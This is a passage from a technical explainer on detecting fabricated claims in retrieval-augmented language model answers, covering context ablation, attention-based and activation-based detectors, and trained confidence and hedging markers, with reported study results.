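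When a fact appears in several places in the context, the remedy is to remove all copies together. A model found passages that stated the same fact, and these were hidden along with the original. For three models, this closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding all the known ones. Removing the copies together shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

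### Facts the model already knows

The illustrative date score of 8.4 applies to a model that had never learned about the bridge. If the model had learned about it, removing passage A might lower the probability of "12 May 1994" only from 0.90 to 0.85, giving a score of 0.06, which is lower than the scores for the invented designer. A low score can therefore mean that the model invented the claim or that it already knew the fact.

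Trinh and colleagues tested this by changing what models knew. They trained three open models on cybersecurity texts and compared the attribution scores of the same passages before and after. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, a related method for long contexts, shifted downwards after training. The passages were also ranked differently, with agreement between the two rankings of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

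They also tried to use the scores to separate passages the model had trained on from passages that were new to it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and the best method reached 0.52.

Replacing a fact is a more direct test than removing it, because the passage and the model's memory then support different answers. If the fact is only removed, the model can still answer from memory. Abbas and colleagues changed a number throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. In the footbridge example, they would change 1994 to 1969 in passage A. An answer of 1969 would show that the model had used the passage, and an answer of 1994 would show that it had relied on memory.

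Among claims with a clear test result, the share from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of six models to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 4.6% when dates moved by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved by 120 to 200 years, perhaps because the model rejected implausible dates. The test also requires changing every copy of the original value. An early version of the experiment left the original numbers in passage titles, where the models could still read them, and this roughly doubled the measured rates.

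Abbas and colleagues then checked whether removing context could identify the claims that came from the model's memory. Leave-one-out scores had an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667 across the six models. ContextCite, tested on one of them, scored 0.507, no better than chance. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the whole context worked best, averaging an AUROC of 0.79.

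Even this comparison mostly measured whether the model had memorized the number. Qwen2.5-7B's uncertainty about the number without any context gave almost the same AUROC (0.778) as the comparison (0.776). But the model usually didn't use the number it had memorized when the passage gave a different one. Of the 220 cases where it could produce the original number without the passages, it followed the edited passage in 191. When used to flag claims from memory, the signal never exceeded a precision of 0.45, so more than half the flags were wrong.

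They also conclude that support checkers are structurally unable to detect answers from memory, because the entailment models they tried scored at chance. Their experiment does not show this, since the edited passages contradicted every answer from memory and a good support checker should have flagged those answers.

### Reading the answer with a second model

A second model, such as the reader in CORTEX, may not know the same things as the model that wrote the answer. If only the original model already knew the footbridge's opening date, removing passage A would cause a large drop only in the second model. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the original model had taken the date from the passage. Trinh and colleagues' experiment shows how much this can matter, since extra training alone reordered the passages.

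A second model may still be good at finding unsupported text. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers on models' activations to find the token where a fabricated span begins. Classifiers using the activations of a model reading another's answer could match or exceed those using the activations of the model that wrote it, even when the reader was smaller. The test sets were small, and one contained only 57 tokens that began a fabricated span. The method didn't remove any context, so the result is evidence about locating fabrications, not about which passages the original model used.

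## Measuring use of the context inside the model

Ablation requires running the model again without part of the context. A checker with access to the model's internal calculations may need only one run, because they show how much weight the model gave to each earlier token and how each layer changed its prediction. Many detectors use these measurements to look for fabrication, assuming that a model relies less on its context when it fabricates. These detectors take little compute, but several tests suggest that they partly measure something other than use of the context.

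For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called activations. Llama-2-7B, the model used in several experiments below, keeps 4,096 per token. The model's layers update these numbers in sequence, each in two stages. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and those before it, and a token's share is the attention it receives. A feed-forward layer then transforms each token's activations separately. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward layers store much of what the model learned in training. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into probabilities for the next token. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

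### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare a head's attention to the prompt with its attention to the answer written so far:

lookback ratio = P / (P + G)

P is the average attention per prompt token, and G is the average per generated token. The prompt includes the instructions and the question as well as the retrieved passages. The next table shows the ratio for one head and two tokens of the footbridge answer, using invented attention values.

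| | "1994" | "Reyes" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 80 | 80 |
| Answer tokens so far | 10 | 24 |
| Total attention to the prompt | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Total attention to the answer | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| P, average per prompt token | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| G, average per answer token | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The ratio uses averages because totals depend on length. A head that spread its attention evenly would have a ratio of 0.5 at both tokens, but the prompt's share of its total attention would fall from 0.89 at "1994" to 0.77 at "Reyes" only because the answer had grown.

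The ratio for a single head predicts fabrication poorly, so Chuang and colleagues calculated it for all 1,024 heads, averaged each head's ratio over a span, and trained a logistic regression to predict from these averages whether the span was fabricated. They trained it on Llama-2-7B's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles. GPT-4o marked the fabricated spans, and its labels agreed with human judgments on 97% of a sample of 70 summaries.

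The table compares the AUROC of this detector with that of a classifier trained directly on the activations of layer 28. In the first two rows, the detector receives spans with boundaries taken from the annotations. In the last two, it classifies every stretch of eight tokens.

| Test | Lookback, trained on questions | Lookback, trained on summaries | Activations, trained on questions | Activations, trained on summaries |
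|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spans, same task | 0.912 | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.833 |
| Known spans, other task | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.836 | 0.847 |
| Eight-token windows, same task | 0.871 | 0.853 | 0.973 | 0.952 |
| Eight-token windows, other task | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.577 | 0.588 |

The last row is closest to ordinary use, where nobody has marked the spans in advance and the text may differ from the training data. The lookback detector is better than chance there, but far from reliable. The activation classifier does best on windows from the task it was trained on but loses almost all its accuracy on the other task, so it had mostly learned features of the training data.

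Even a weak detector can help a model choose between drafts. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write eight versions of each eight-token chunk of a summary and kept the one with the best lookback score. Across summaries of 1,000 news articles, this lowered the number with fabrications from 510 to 414.

A higher ratio goes with sound text for some heads and with fabrication for others, so the detector does not treat all attention to the prompt as a sign of sound text. On summaries, it had an AUROC of 0.754 with only the 100 heads that most strongly indicate sound text, 0.744 with only the 100 that most strongly indicate fabrication, and 0.853 with all heads. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the heads whose higher ratios go with fabrication keep the answer consistent with itself, so they need to attend to what the model has already written.

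The model computes its attention before the software draws the next token, so the attention values at the step that produced "Reyes" would be the same if the software had drawn a different surname. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes each token by the attention at the following step, when the token is part of the model's input.

### Copying from the context and adding stored knowledge

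In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) try to measure what the model took from a passage, which attention to the passage does not show. They use two scores, one for the context and one for knowledge stored in the model.

The external context score belongs to a single attention head:

1. Find the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention from the head.
2. Average the final-layer activations of those tokens.
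3. Calculate the cosine similarity between this average and the final-layer activations of the generated token. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction.

An attention head should score high if it attends to "1994" in passage A while the model writes "1994", and lower if it attends to "repairs" in passage B while the model writes "Reyes".

The parametric knowledge score belongs to a feed-forward layer. It uses the logit lens, a technique that converts activations from the middle of the model into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. The score is the difference between these probabilities before and after the feed-forward layer:

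parametric knowledge score = JSD(p before, p after)

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A layer that turned a weak preference for "Anna" into a strong one would have a high score.

Sun and colleagues calculated both scores for Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth. In 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads, the external context score was higher on average for sound answers than for answers with fabrications. The heads that best separated the two groups also tended to be copying heads, which reproduce the tokens they attend to, although the correlations were moderate (0.41 and 0.46). In the later layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher for answers with fabrications.

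The team then added noise to the attention of the copying heads, or amplified the later feed-forward layers, and measured how much less likely the model became to produce sound answers. Both changes reduced that likelihood more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. Because the experiment used only sound answers, it shows that these components matter when the model writes sound text, but not that they caused the fabrications in RAGTruth.

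They found that fabrications arose mainly because the model lost information that its attention heads had attended to, and less often because the heads had ignored it. A detector that only measures where the heads attend would miss many of these cases.

ReDeEP's detector combines the two scores. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) lists its AUROC on RAGTruth as 0.733 when it scores tokens and 0.746 for larger chunks, with F1 scores of 0.713 and 0.695.

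The parametric knowledge score is based on the assumption that any change a feed-forward layer makes comes from stored knowledge, but the layer may also be processing information that the attention heads have just brought in from the context. *FACTUM* (2026) reports that strong feed-forward activity correlates with correct citations in long answers, which is the opposite of what we would expect from ReDeEP's account.

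### A classifier built from the two scores

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, use the scores as inputs to a classifier. They chose Qwen3-0.6b, a small model with 28 layers of 16 heads, which gives 448 external context scores and 28 parametric knowledge scores for each sentence. They reduced these 476 scores to 341 by removing those that largely repeated others.

To get training data, the researchers had the model answer 3,000 questions about companies' financial reports. The encoder LettuceDetect marked the fabricated spans, and two language models then checked its result for each answer. The researchers kept the 1,852 answers on which at least one of the two models agreed with LettuceDetect. These contained 7,799 sentences, of which 3,393 were labelled as fabricated. The best of four classifiers, a support vector machine, had an F1 of 0.766 on sentences held out from training.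 A more flexible classifier scored 0.998 on its training data but only 0.751 on the held-out sentences.

The next table compares how well the classifier and prompted judges identified answers containing a fabrication. In the last three columns, Qwen3-0.6b read answers written by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Detector | Own answers: precision | Recall | F1 | GPT-4.1 mini's answers: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
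| InterpDetect | 0.639 | 0.898 | 0.747 | 0.629 | 0.940 | 0.754 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.773 | 0.930 | 0.844 | 0.917 | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-0.6b, prompted | 0.703 | 0.203 | 0.315 | 0.788 | 0.313 | 0.448 |

The small model detected fabrications poorly when asked directly, but a classifier using the model's internal scores found most of the answers that contained them. More than a third of the classifier's flags were wrong, partly because it flags an answer if any one sentence looks fabricated. The labels came from other detectors, so the results measure agreement with those detectors, and the classifier may have learned their mistakes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences labelled as fabricated were probably sound.

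ReDeEP's link between the external context score and copying heads did not appear in tests on Qwen3-0.6b. The general pattern did hold, as fabricated answers had lower context scores and higher scores in the late feed-forward layers.

### Attention sinks

An attention head often puts much of its weight on tokens that carry little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. They may serve a purpose, because a head's weights must add up to 1, and the head can put that weight on a sink when it has nothing useful to contribute.

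Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, argue that several attention-based detectors depend on these sinks without being designed to. They define a token's sink score as the average attention it receives from later tokens. One earlier method uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the attention values, and they show that each eigenvalue equals a token's sink score minus that token's attention to itself. The lookback ratio is less directly linked to sinks. Because attention adds up to 1, a sink in either the prompt or the answer leaves less attention for the other, which can change the ratio.

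The strongest sink is almost always in the prompt, which creates a problem for the footbridge calculation. Suppose that 0.80 of the 0.96 that "1994" gave to the prompt went to the start marker. The other 79 prompt tokens, including both passages, would then share 0.16, an average of 0.002. Without the marker, the ratio would be:

0.002 / (0.002 + 0.004) ≈ 0.34

Most of the original ratio of 0.75 came from a token with no information about the bridge, so the ratio is weak evidence that the model relied strongly on the context.

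Binkowski and colleagues built a detector from the few highest sink scores of each attention head. Across four models and seven datasets, it had the highest AUROC of the attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 comparisons. Its lead was usually under 2%, so the result mainly shows that sink scores are about as informative as the more elaborate measures.

In their tests of the lookback ratio, AUROC across the four models was 0.77 to 0.78 on SQuADv2, where the model answers from a passage, 0.82 to 0.84 on school mathematics problems, and 0.81 to 0.87 on trivia questions without any passage. Because the datasets differ in difficulty, these figures do not show that the ratio works better without a passage. But the ratio can separate right answers from wrong ones even when there is no source to rely on. A classifier trained on it must therefore be detecting something besides use of retrieved text,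 perhaps a general difference in the model's processing when it makes an error.

Attention may still be useful for detection, since a signal can predict fabrication without measuring grounding. But a low ratio at "Reyes" would not show that the model had ignored the passages, and a high ratio at "1994" would not show that it had read the date in passage A. Binkowski and colleagues also caution that their evidence is correlational, since they have not tested whether changing the sinks changes the number of fabrications.

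Other measures use the distribution of attention as well as the amount that goes to the context. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*, combine features that indicate whether a token is influential, whether attention favours a few tokens, and whether the model draws on a narrow or broad part of the context. Their detector beat strong baselines on tasks with longer inputs, such as summarising text and writing descriptions from data.

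### Moving to another task

Matys and colleagues count only attention to the retrieved passage, not to the start marker or the instructions. Their simplest detector, AggTruth Sum, adds up this attention for each head. They trained it on one task and tested it on two datasets from another task, using eight-token windows. The table gives the AUROC on both datasets for Llama-2-7B.

| Detector | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
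|---|---|---|
| AggTruth Sum | 0.670 and 0.710 | 0.724 and 0.660 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.643 and 0.681 | 0.523 and 0.521 |
| Activations of layer 24 | 0.625 and 0.629 | 0.707 and 0.628 |

When trained on summaries and tested on questions, the lookback detector was close to chance, although Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.66 for the same transfer. AggTruth was steadier, but its figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the set of heads that did best on the test data. When the detector used all the heads, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.582.

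Classifiers trained on activations could fail on data from outside their training dataset. One that used the last layer of Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.995 in validation on summaries from its training dataset, but 0.582 on summaries from another dataset and 0.316 on a set of questions. An AUROC of 0.316 is well below 0.5, which means the classifier usually gave sound text a higher risk score than fabricated text.

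Singh and colleagues tested transfer to new documents. They ran finished answers and their sources through seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They then extracted signals such as attention to the source, the strength of feed-forward activity and the overlap in wording, and trained a set of classifiers on them. Like CORTEX, this method works for answers from closed models such as GPT-4.

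On RAGTruth, the best AUROC for each reader was between 0.814 and 0.837, and the largest readers were only slightly better than the smallest. All of them scored higher than ReDeEP, but the comparison favours them because they learned from more than 10,000 labelled RAGTruth examples and could use a separate support checker's verdict as a signal. They still scored well below the fine-tuned judge in the earlier comparison, which reached at least 0.918 on each of RAGTruth's tasks.

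On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets not used in training, the readers scored 5.1 to 7.9 percentage points lower than MiniCheck-FT5, a small model that compares claims with sources directly. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sound and fabricated items. Six to nine of the 19 signals reversed, so values that had indicated fabrication in training now indicated sound text. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the length of the sources. They had cut the training sources to 1,200 characters, while those in the new collection averaged about 3,000. A sound answer shares a smaller proportion of its words with a longer source, for example, so low overlap no longer suggests fabrication. They expect training on longer sources to close most of the gap, but haven't yet shown that it does.

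### Moving to another model

In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) calculated lookback ratios for the same fabricated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The correlation between the ratios of heads in the same positions was 0.04, so a head's ratio in one model gave almost no information about the ratio of the corresponding head in the other.

LEMON is designed so that the order of the attention heads within a layer does not affect its predictions. It treats the tokens as points in a network connected by attention and applies the same operations to every head. It also uses the probability of each token. The team trained it on RAGTruth answers from five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each model had been held out. Qwen2.5-32B labeled the answers from models that RAGTruth does not cover. The table shows the average token-level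 AUROC.

| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| Token probabilities | 0.598 |
| Lookback ratio, after matching the heads | 0.571 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.515 |
| Activations of layer 24 | 0.514 |

Without any matching, the lookback ratio and the activation classifier were no better than guessing. Chuang and colleagues had more success moving their detector from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, scoring 0.735 and 0.782 on known spans from another task. But the two models belong to the same family, and Chuang and colleagues first ran the same texts through both to work out how the heads corresponded. On eight-token windows, their scores fell to 0.588 and 0.605, close to the 0.571 for matched heads in the later study.

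LEMON kept its accuracy on ten further models and two new datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.677 compared with 0.538 for token probabilities. The models answered from memory, so the test measured how well LEMON finds errors, not whether it can tell if a model used a passage. An AUROC of about 0.69 is too low to flag individual words reliably. LEMON's main advantage is that it can score text as the model generates it, and it added only 6% to 8% to the running time of a 13-billion-parameter model.

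### A test on clinical summaries

*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) tested internal signals on hospital discharge summaries, where an error is often a single drug or number in an otherwise correct sentence. The main dataset has 100 summaries written by doctors, each with a longer record of the patient's stay. Two medical experts had marked the facts that the record did not support, which made up 7.33% of the tokens. A second dataset has 100 summaries written by language models, with 2.05% of tokens unsupported.

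As in CORTEX, the team ran each summary through an open model twice, once with the record and once without. They extracted up to 454 features per token from the two runs for models with seven or eight billion parameters, and up to 886 for the largest model. The features included attention to the record, changes between layers, the probabilities of neighbouring tokens and the effect of removing the record. A classifier based on decision trees then scored each token. The table compares its average precision on three of the six models with that of the best of eight methods the team adapted from other tasks.

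| Reading model | Doctors' summaries: best baseline | Trained classifier | Model-written summaries: best baseline | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.092 | 0.602 | 0.207 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.117 | 0.514 | 0.139 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.109 | 0.393 | 0.183 | 0.194 |

Random guessing would score about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries, and the best baseline with Mistral-7B scored only 0.09. The classifier learned from labelled examples of unsupported facts, while most of the baselines measure a model's uncertainty without such training. The gap therefore reflects the labelled examples as well as the internal features. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the classifier with a judge or an encoder trained to check support, so it is unclear whether using the model's internal features was necessary.

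The most useful feature was the change in the model's raw scores for the next token when the record was removed. The second most useful was the average probability of the surrounding tokens, which helps because unsupported words tend to occur together. The larger models did worse, perhaps because the team sampled a smaller proportion of their layers.

The classifier would have looked better if measured by AUROC. With BioMistral-7B, a model trained on medical text, its AUROC was 0.891 but its average precision was 0.548. When only one token in 14 is unsupported, a detector can rank most supported tokens correctly and still raise many false alarms.

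Doctors wrote the summaries in the main dataset, so the test checks only whether the context supports each fact. Some of the unsupported facts may be true, since a doctor may know about a patient's usual medication from another source.

### What internal measurements cannot establish

High attention to a token doesn't prove that the token affected the output. An attention head multiplies each token's value vector, a list of numbers, by the attention the token receives, then adds up the results. For example, a start marker with an attention of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. A word in passage A with an attention of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 contributes more, a vector of length 0.1. Later layers can also discard or override what a head contributed, as Sun and colleagues found. To show that a component affects the output, researchers have to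 change it and observe the result, as in the patching experiment on Llama-3.1-8B's citations.

A model can also misread a passage it uses. If it mistook the repair date in passage B for the opening date, its heads might attend strongly to "2011" and copy it into the answer. The lookback ratio and the external context score could then both be high, and the parametric knowledge score low, so none of them would reveal the error.

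A trained classifier may also have learned features specific to its dataset, such as the length of the sources or the style of one model's errors. As with support checkers, labelled examples from the team's own documents are the best protection, but collecting them removes some of the method's cost advantage. Another approach is to make the classifier's features easier to inspect. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) separate activations into simpler components and look for those linked to unfaithful answers. They describe earlier detectors based on internal representations as limited in accuracy.

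Many teams can't make these measurements. Closed models do not expose their activations or attention, and even with an open model, fast software such as flash-attention does not store the attention values. A separate open model can help judge whether the context supports the generated text, but it can't show what the original model used.

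## Markers of doubt that the model writes itself

A model can also mark its own doubts. It can put a confidence score after each sentence, write a special token that means "uncertain", or use hedging words such as "probably". Unlike source tags, these markers concern how likely the model is to be right, not where a claim came from. Getting them can take no more than an instruction in the prompt, so they also work with closed models. With invented scores from 0 to 10, the footbridge answer might read:

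"The Tarn Hill footbridge opened on 12 May 1994 and cost £2.1 million (9). Anna Reyes designed it (3). The Channel Tunnel opened the same year (10)."

A reader who checked only the sentences scored below 5 would find the invented designer. The Channel Tunnel sentence deserves its high score because it is true, although neither passage supports it. The misprinted date would also go unchecked, since nothing indicated to the model that passage A was wrong.

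### What a calibrated marker means

If a marker is calibrated, about 80 of 100 sentences marked 0.8 will be true. A checker who flagged all 100 as errors would have a precision of about 20%, even though the marker was working as intended.

To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size nₘ of each group:

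ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose another 100 sentences are marked 0.6 but only 40 are true. The ECE for all 200 is then ½ × |0.8 − 0.8| + ½ × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.1.

A marker can have a low ECE and still fail to separate true sentences from false ones. If 70% of a model's sentences are true and it marks every sentence 0.7, the ECE is 0, but the AUROC is 0.5 because every sentence has the same score.

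### How models learn to write markers

Models can be trained to mark doubt with special tokens. Self-RAG (2023) trained a model to write "reflection tokens" as it retrieved passages and criticized its own text, including tokens for whether a passage supported a statement. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an "I don't know" token to existing models and continued their training on ordinary text. Whenever a model's top prediction was wrong, part of the training target moved from the right word to the new token. If a model completed "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" at a probability of 0.5 and "France" at 0.2, the new target would be 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for the token. An extra penalty discouraged the token when the prediction was right. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the share of Mistral-7B's attempted answers that were right rose from 35.5% to 78.1%,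 but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5%.

Newer methods train models to write scores that match the facts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, had models write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A second model then checked the sentence against evidence and graded its accuracy on the same scale. With both numbers divided by 10, c for confidence and f for accuracy, the main part of the reward depends on:

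f × ln c + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

For a completely false sentence, the formula gives −0.11 at a confidence of 0.1, −0.69 at 0.5 and −2.30 at 0.9, so it penalizes confident errors by far the most. It penalizes only a confidence score that is too high for the sentence, not the false sentence itself.

The trained models can also score the sentences of a finished text. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that their method is 20 times faster than sampling several answers and comparing them.

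### A score at the end or a marker during reasoning

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to express doubt at two different points. In one version, it gives a confidence p after its final answer. The reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. For an answer with a probability q of being right, the expected reward is:

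q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

This is highest when p = q. If q is 0.8, for example, stating 0.8 earns 0.64 on average, while stating 1.0 earns 0.60.

Before training, the model's average confidence was 0.87, but only 35% of its answers were right. Training lowered the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and barely changed accuracy. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Some scores were still too high. In a test on 500 questions, the model gave a confidence of about 0.6 on 182 of them, but only 38% of those answers were right.

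In the other version, the model writes an "uncertain" marker whenever its reasoning seems unreliable. The rewards are:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 5 | 3.5 |
| **Wrong answer** | −2 | 0 |

Adding the marker lowers the score by 1.5 points if the answer is right and raises it by 2 if the answer is wrong. It therefore raises the expected score when the chance of an error is above 1.5/3.5, or 43%, so a marked answer can still be more likely right than wrong.

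Across six sets of factual questions, 71.5% of the trained model's answers were wrong. The marker appeared with 82% of the wrong answers and 36% of the right ones, which gives a precision of 85%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the model marked 94.6% of its responses. The marker added almost no information there, because 94.1% of the marked responses were wrong, compared with 93.4% of all responses.

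A marker in the middle of the reasoning could show where an error began, which a single score at the end cannot do. But these figures depend only on whether the final answer was right, so they don't show whether the marker appeared next to the faulty step.

### Hedging words

People disagree about how likely "probably" is, and a model might use the word in its own way but consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. The prompt told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, the researchers sampled more answers to the same question and had a judge model count how many contradicted it:

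internal confidence = 1 − contradicting answers / sampled answers

If two of ten new answers named another designer for the footbridge, the internal confidence in "Anna Reyes designed it" would be 0.8. The researchers then averaged this figure over all sentences containing a given hedge.

Different hedges had similar averages. The standard deviation of these averages within a dataset, divided by their mean, was 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.16 for GPT-5 and no more than 0.29 for any model. If the mean were 0.8, a ratio of 0.08 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.06.

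The same hedge also reflected different levels of confidence on different tasks. A model's average internal confidence when it used a hedge on one dataset differed from its confidence in new sentences with that hedge by 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on another.

The order of the hedges, from least to most confident, looked more stable, but much of that stability came from counting the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without that marker, the correlation between rankings on different datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a sentence contains a hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge it contains.

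Models may learn hedges partly as a style that suits difficult subjects. For several models, the average confidence behind a hedge had a correlation above 0.6 with accuracy on the dataset. A prompt that stressed the model's insight into its own uncertainty made the hedges even harder to tell apart.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separate the confidence from the wording. Their models learn to write a number after each sentence, and a second model then turns the numbers into suitable hedges. The main reward is for numbers that match the internal confidence, again estimated from repeated samples. The model also predicts what share of its numbers will match, and the accuracy of that prediction is:

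Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer's numbers match better than average, training multiplies this part of its advantage by 1 + Z. A model that predicts 0.7 when the actual share is 0.9 has a Z of 0.96.

The team trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means stated and internal confidence agree perfectly.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-prediction |
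|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

With a prompt designed to improve this agreement, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The trained models therefore reported their own consistency much better than larger models did, but a consistent answer can still be false. If a model fabricated the name Anna Reyes and gave it in every sample, a stated confidence of 1.0 would receive the highest possible score. The trained Llama model still answered only 41% of the questions correctly.

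### Doubt that someone else inserts

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether a model's confidence drops when it makes a mistake. Four open models solved mathematics problems and stated after each step how confident they were in that step and in all the steps so far. Claude Opus 5.5 looked for the first wrong step in each solution and found one in 2,017 solutions. Its results matched a human check in 28 of 30 cases.

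Theron then cut some solutions off after the wrong step, set both confidence figures to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron did the same after correct steps to measure the harm done by needless doubt. The last four columns of the table give the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Own confidence in the wrong step | AUROC of own confidence | Wrong step, 95% inserted | Wrong step, 10% inserted | Sound step, 95% inserted | Sound step, 10% inserted |
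|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 0.536 | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 0.552 | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 0.522 | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 0.500 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The AUROC compares only steps at the same position. An early error makes later steps more likely to be wrong, so the step number alone predicts errors with an AUROC of about 0.7, better than any of the models' own scores.

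The models corrected more mistakes after an inserted 10%, yet they almost never wrote such a low figure themselves when they went wrong. They also abandoned sound work when the inserted doubt was misplaced. An outside checker that inserts doubt therefore has to be right often enough to do more good than harm:

minimum precision = harm on sound steps / (gain on wrong steps + harm on sound steps)

For Llama, this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. It is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

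These models are small, and a wrong calculation differs from an invented fact. They also had no special training in judging their own work, and Guo and colleagues show how much such training can change. It is unclear whether the models fail to detect the error or detect it internally but fail to express it as a number.

### Confidence mistaken for support

When a model answers from retrieved passages, a reader may take high confidence to mean that the passages support the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found that this confidence does not reliably indicate even whether the answer is correct. They tested four open models on four question sets, with three retrieved passages per question. Averaged over the question sets, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58 for every combination of model and search method.

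They examined two of the models more closely by supplying one passage with the right answer and adding two others. When the extra passages were irrelevant, the models became more confident, although they had no more evidence than before. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same, while the ECE rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. In the footbridge example, a few passages about other bridges could raise the score for Anna Reyes even if they contain nothing about a designer.

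The team improved calibration by fine-tuning the models on about 2,000 examples in which the model first judges how useful each passage is. One rule for these examples is that when passages contradict the right answer, the model should fall back on what it learned in training, with the confidence it would have had without any passages. This may make the score a better guide to whether an answer is true, but it makes the score less useful for checking whether the passages support that answer. A model that had learned the footbridge's real opening date, 21 May, might then give 12 May a low score, even though passage A supports it.

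### When these markers are worth having

If the retrieved passages are available, comparing each claim with them tests support more directly than markers do. Markers are most useful with a closed model and no retrieved text, where the main alternatives are looking up each claim or paying for repeated samples.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested 18 open and closed models without retrieval. Each model could answer a question or write one of two tokens, one for questions with no definite answer and one for questions beyond its abilities. On factual questions, the F1 for the second token was 0.67 for both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, 0.49 for GPT-5 mini and 0.29 for Gemini 3 Flash. The measure doesn't penalize models for declining questions they could have answered, so readers need to consider accuracy too. GPT-5 mini answered only 2.4% of the factual questions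 correctly.

Better reasoning did not reliably produce better markers. On mathematics problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but its F1 for the second token was 0, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary version. A team should test the exact model it plans to use.

Markers are also useful for deciding when to search for more information, because a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary search. Guo and colleagues tried this on 2,500 questions.

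| When the system searches | Questions with a search | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 25.9% |
| Always | 100% | 28.4% |
| Untrained model writes the "uncertain" marker | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| Trained model writes the "uncertain" marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |
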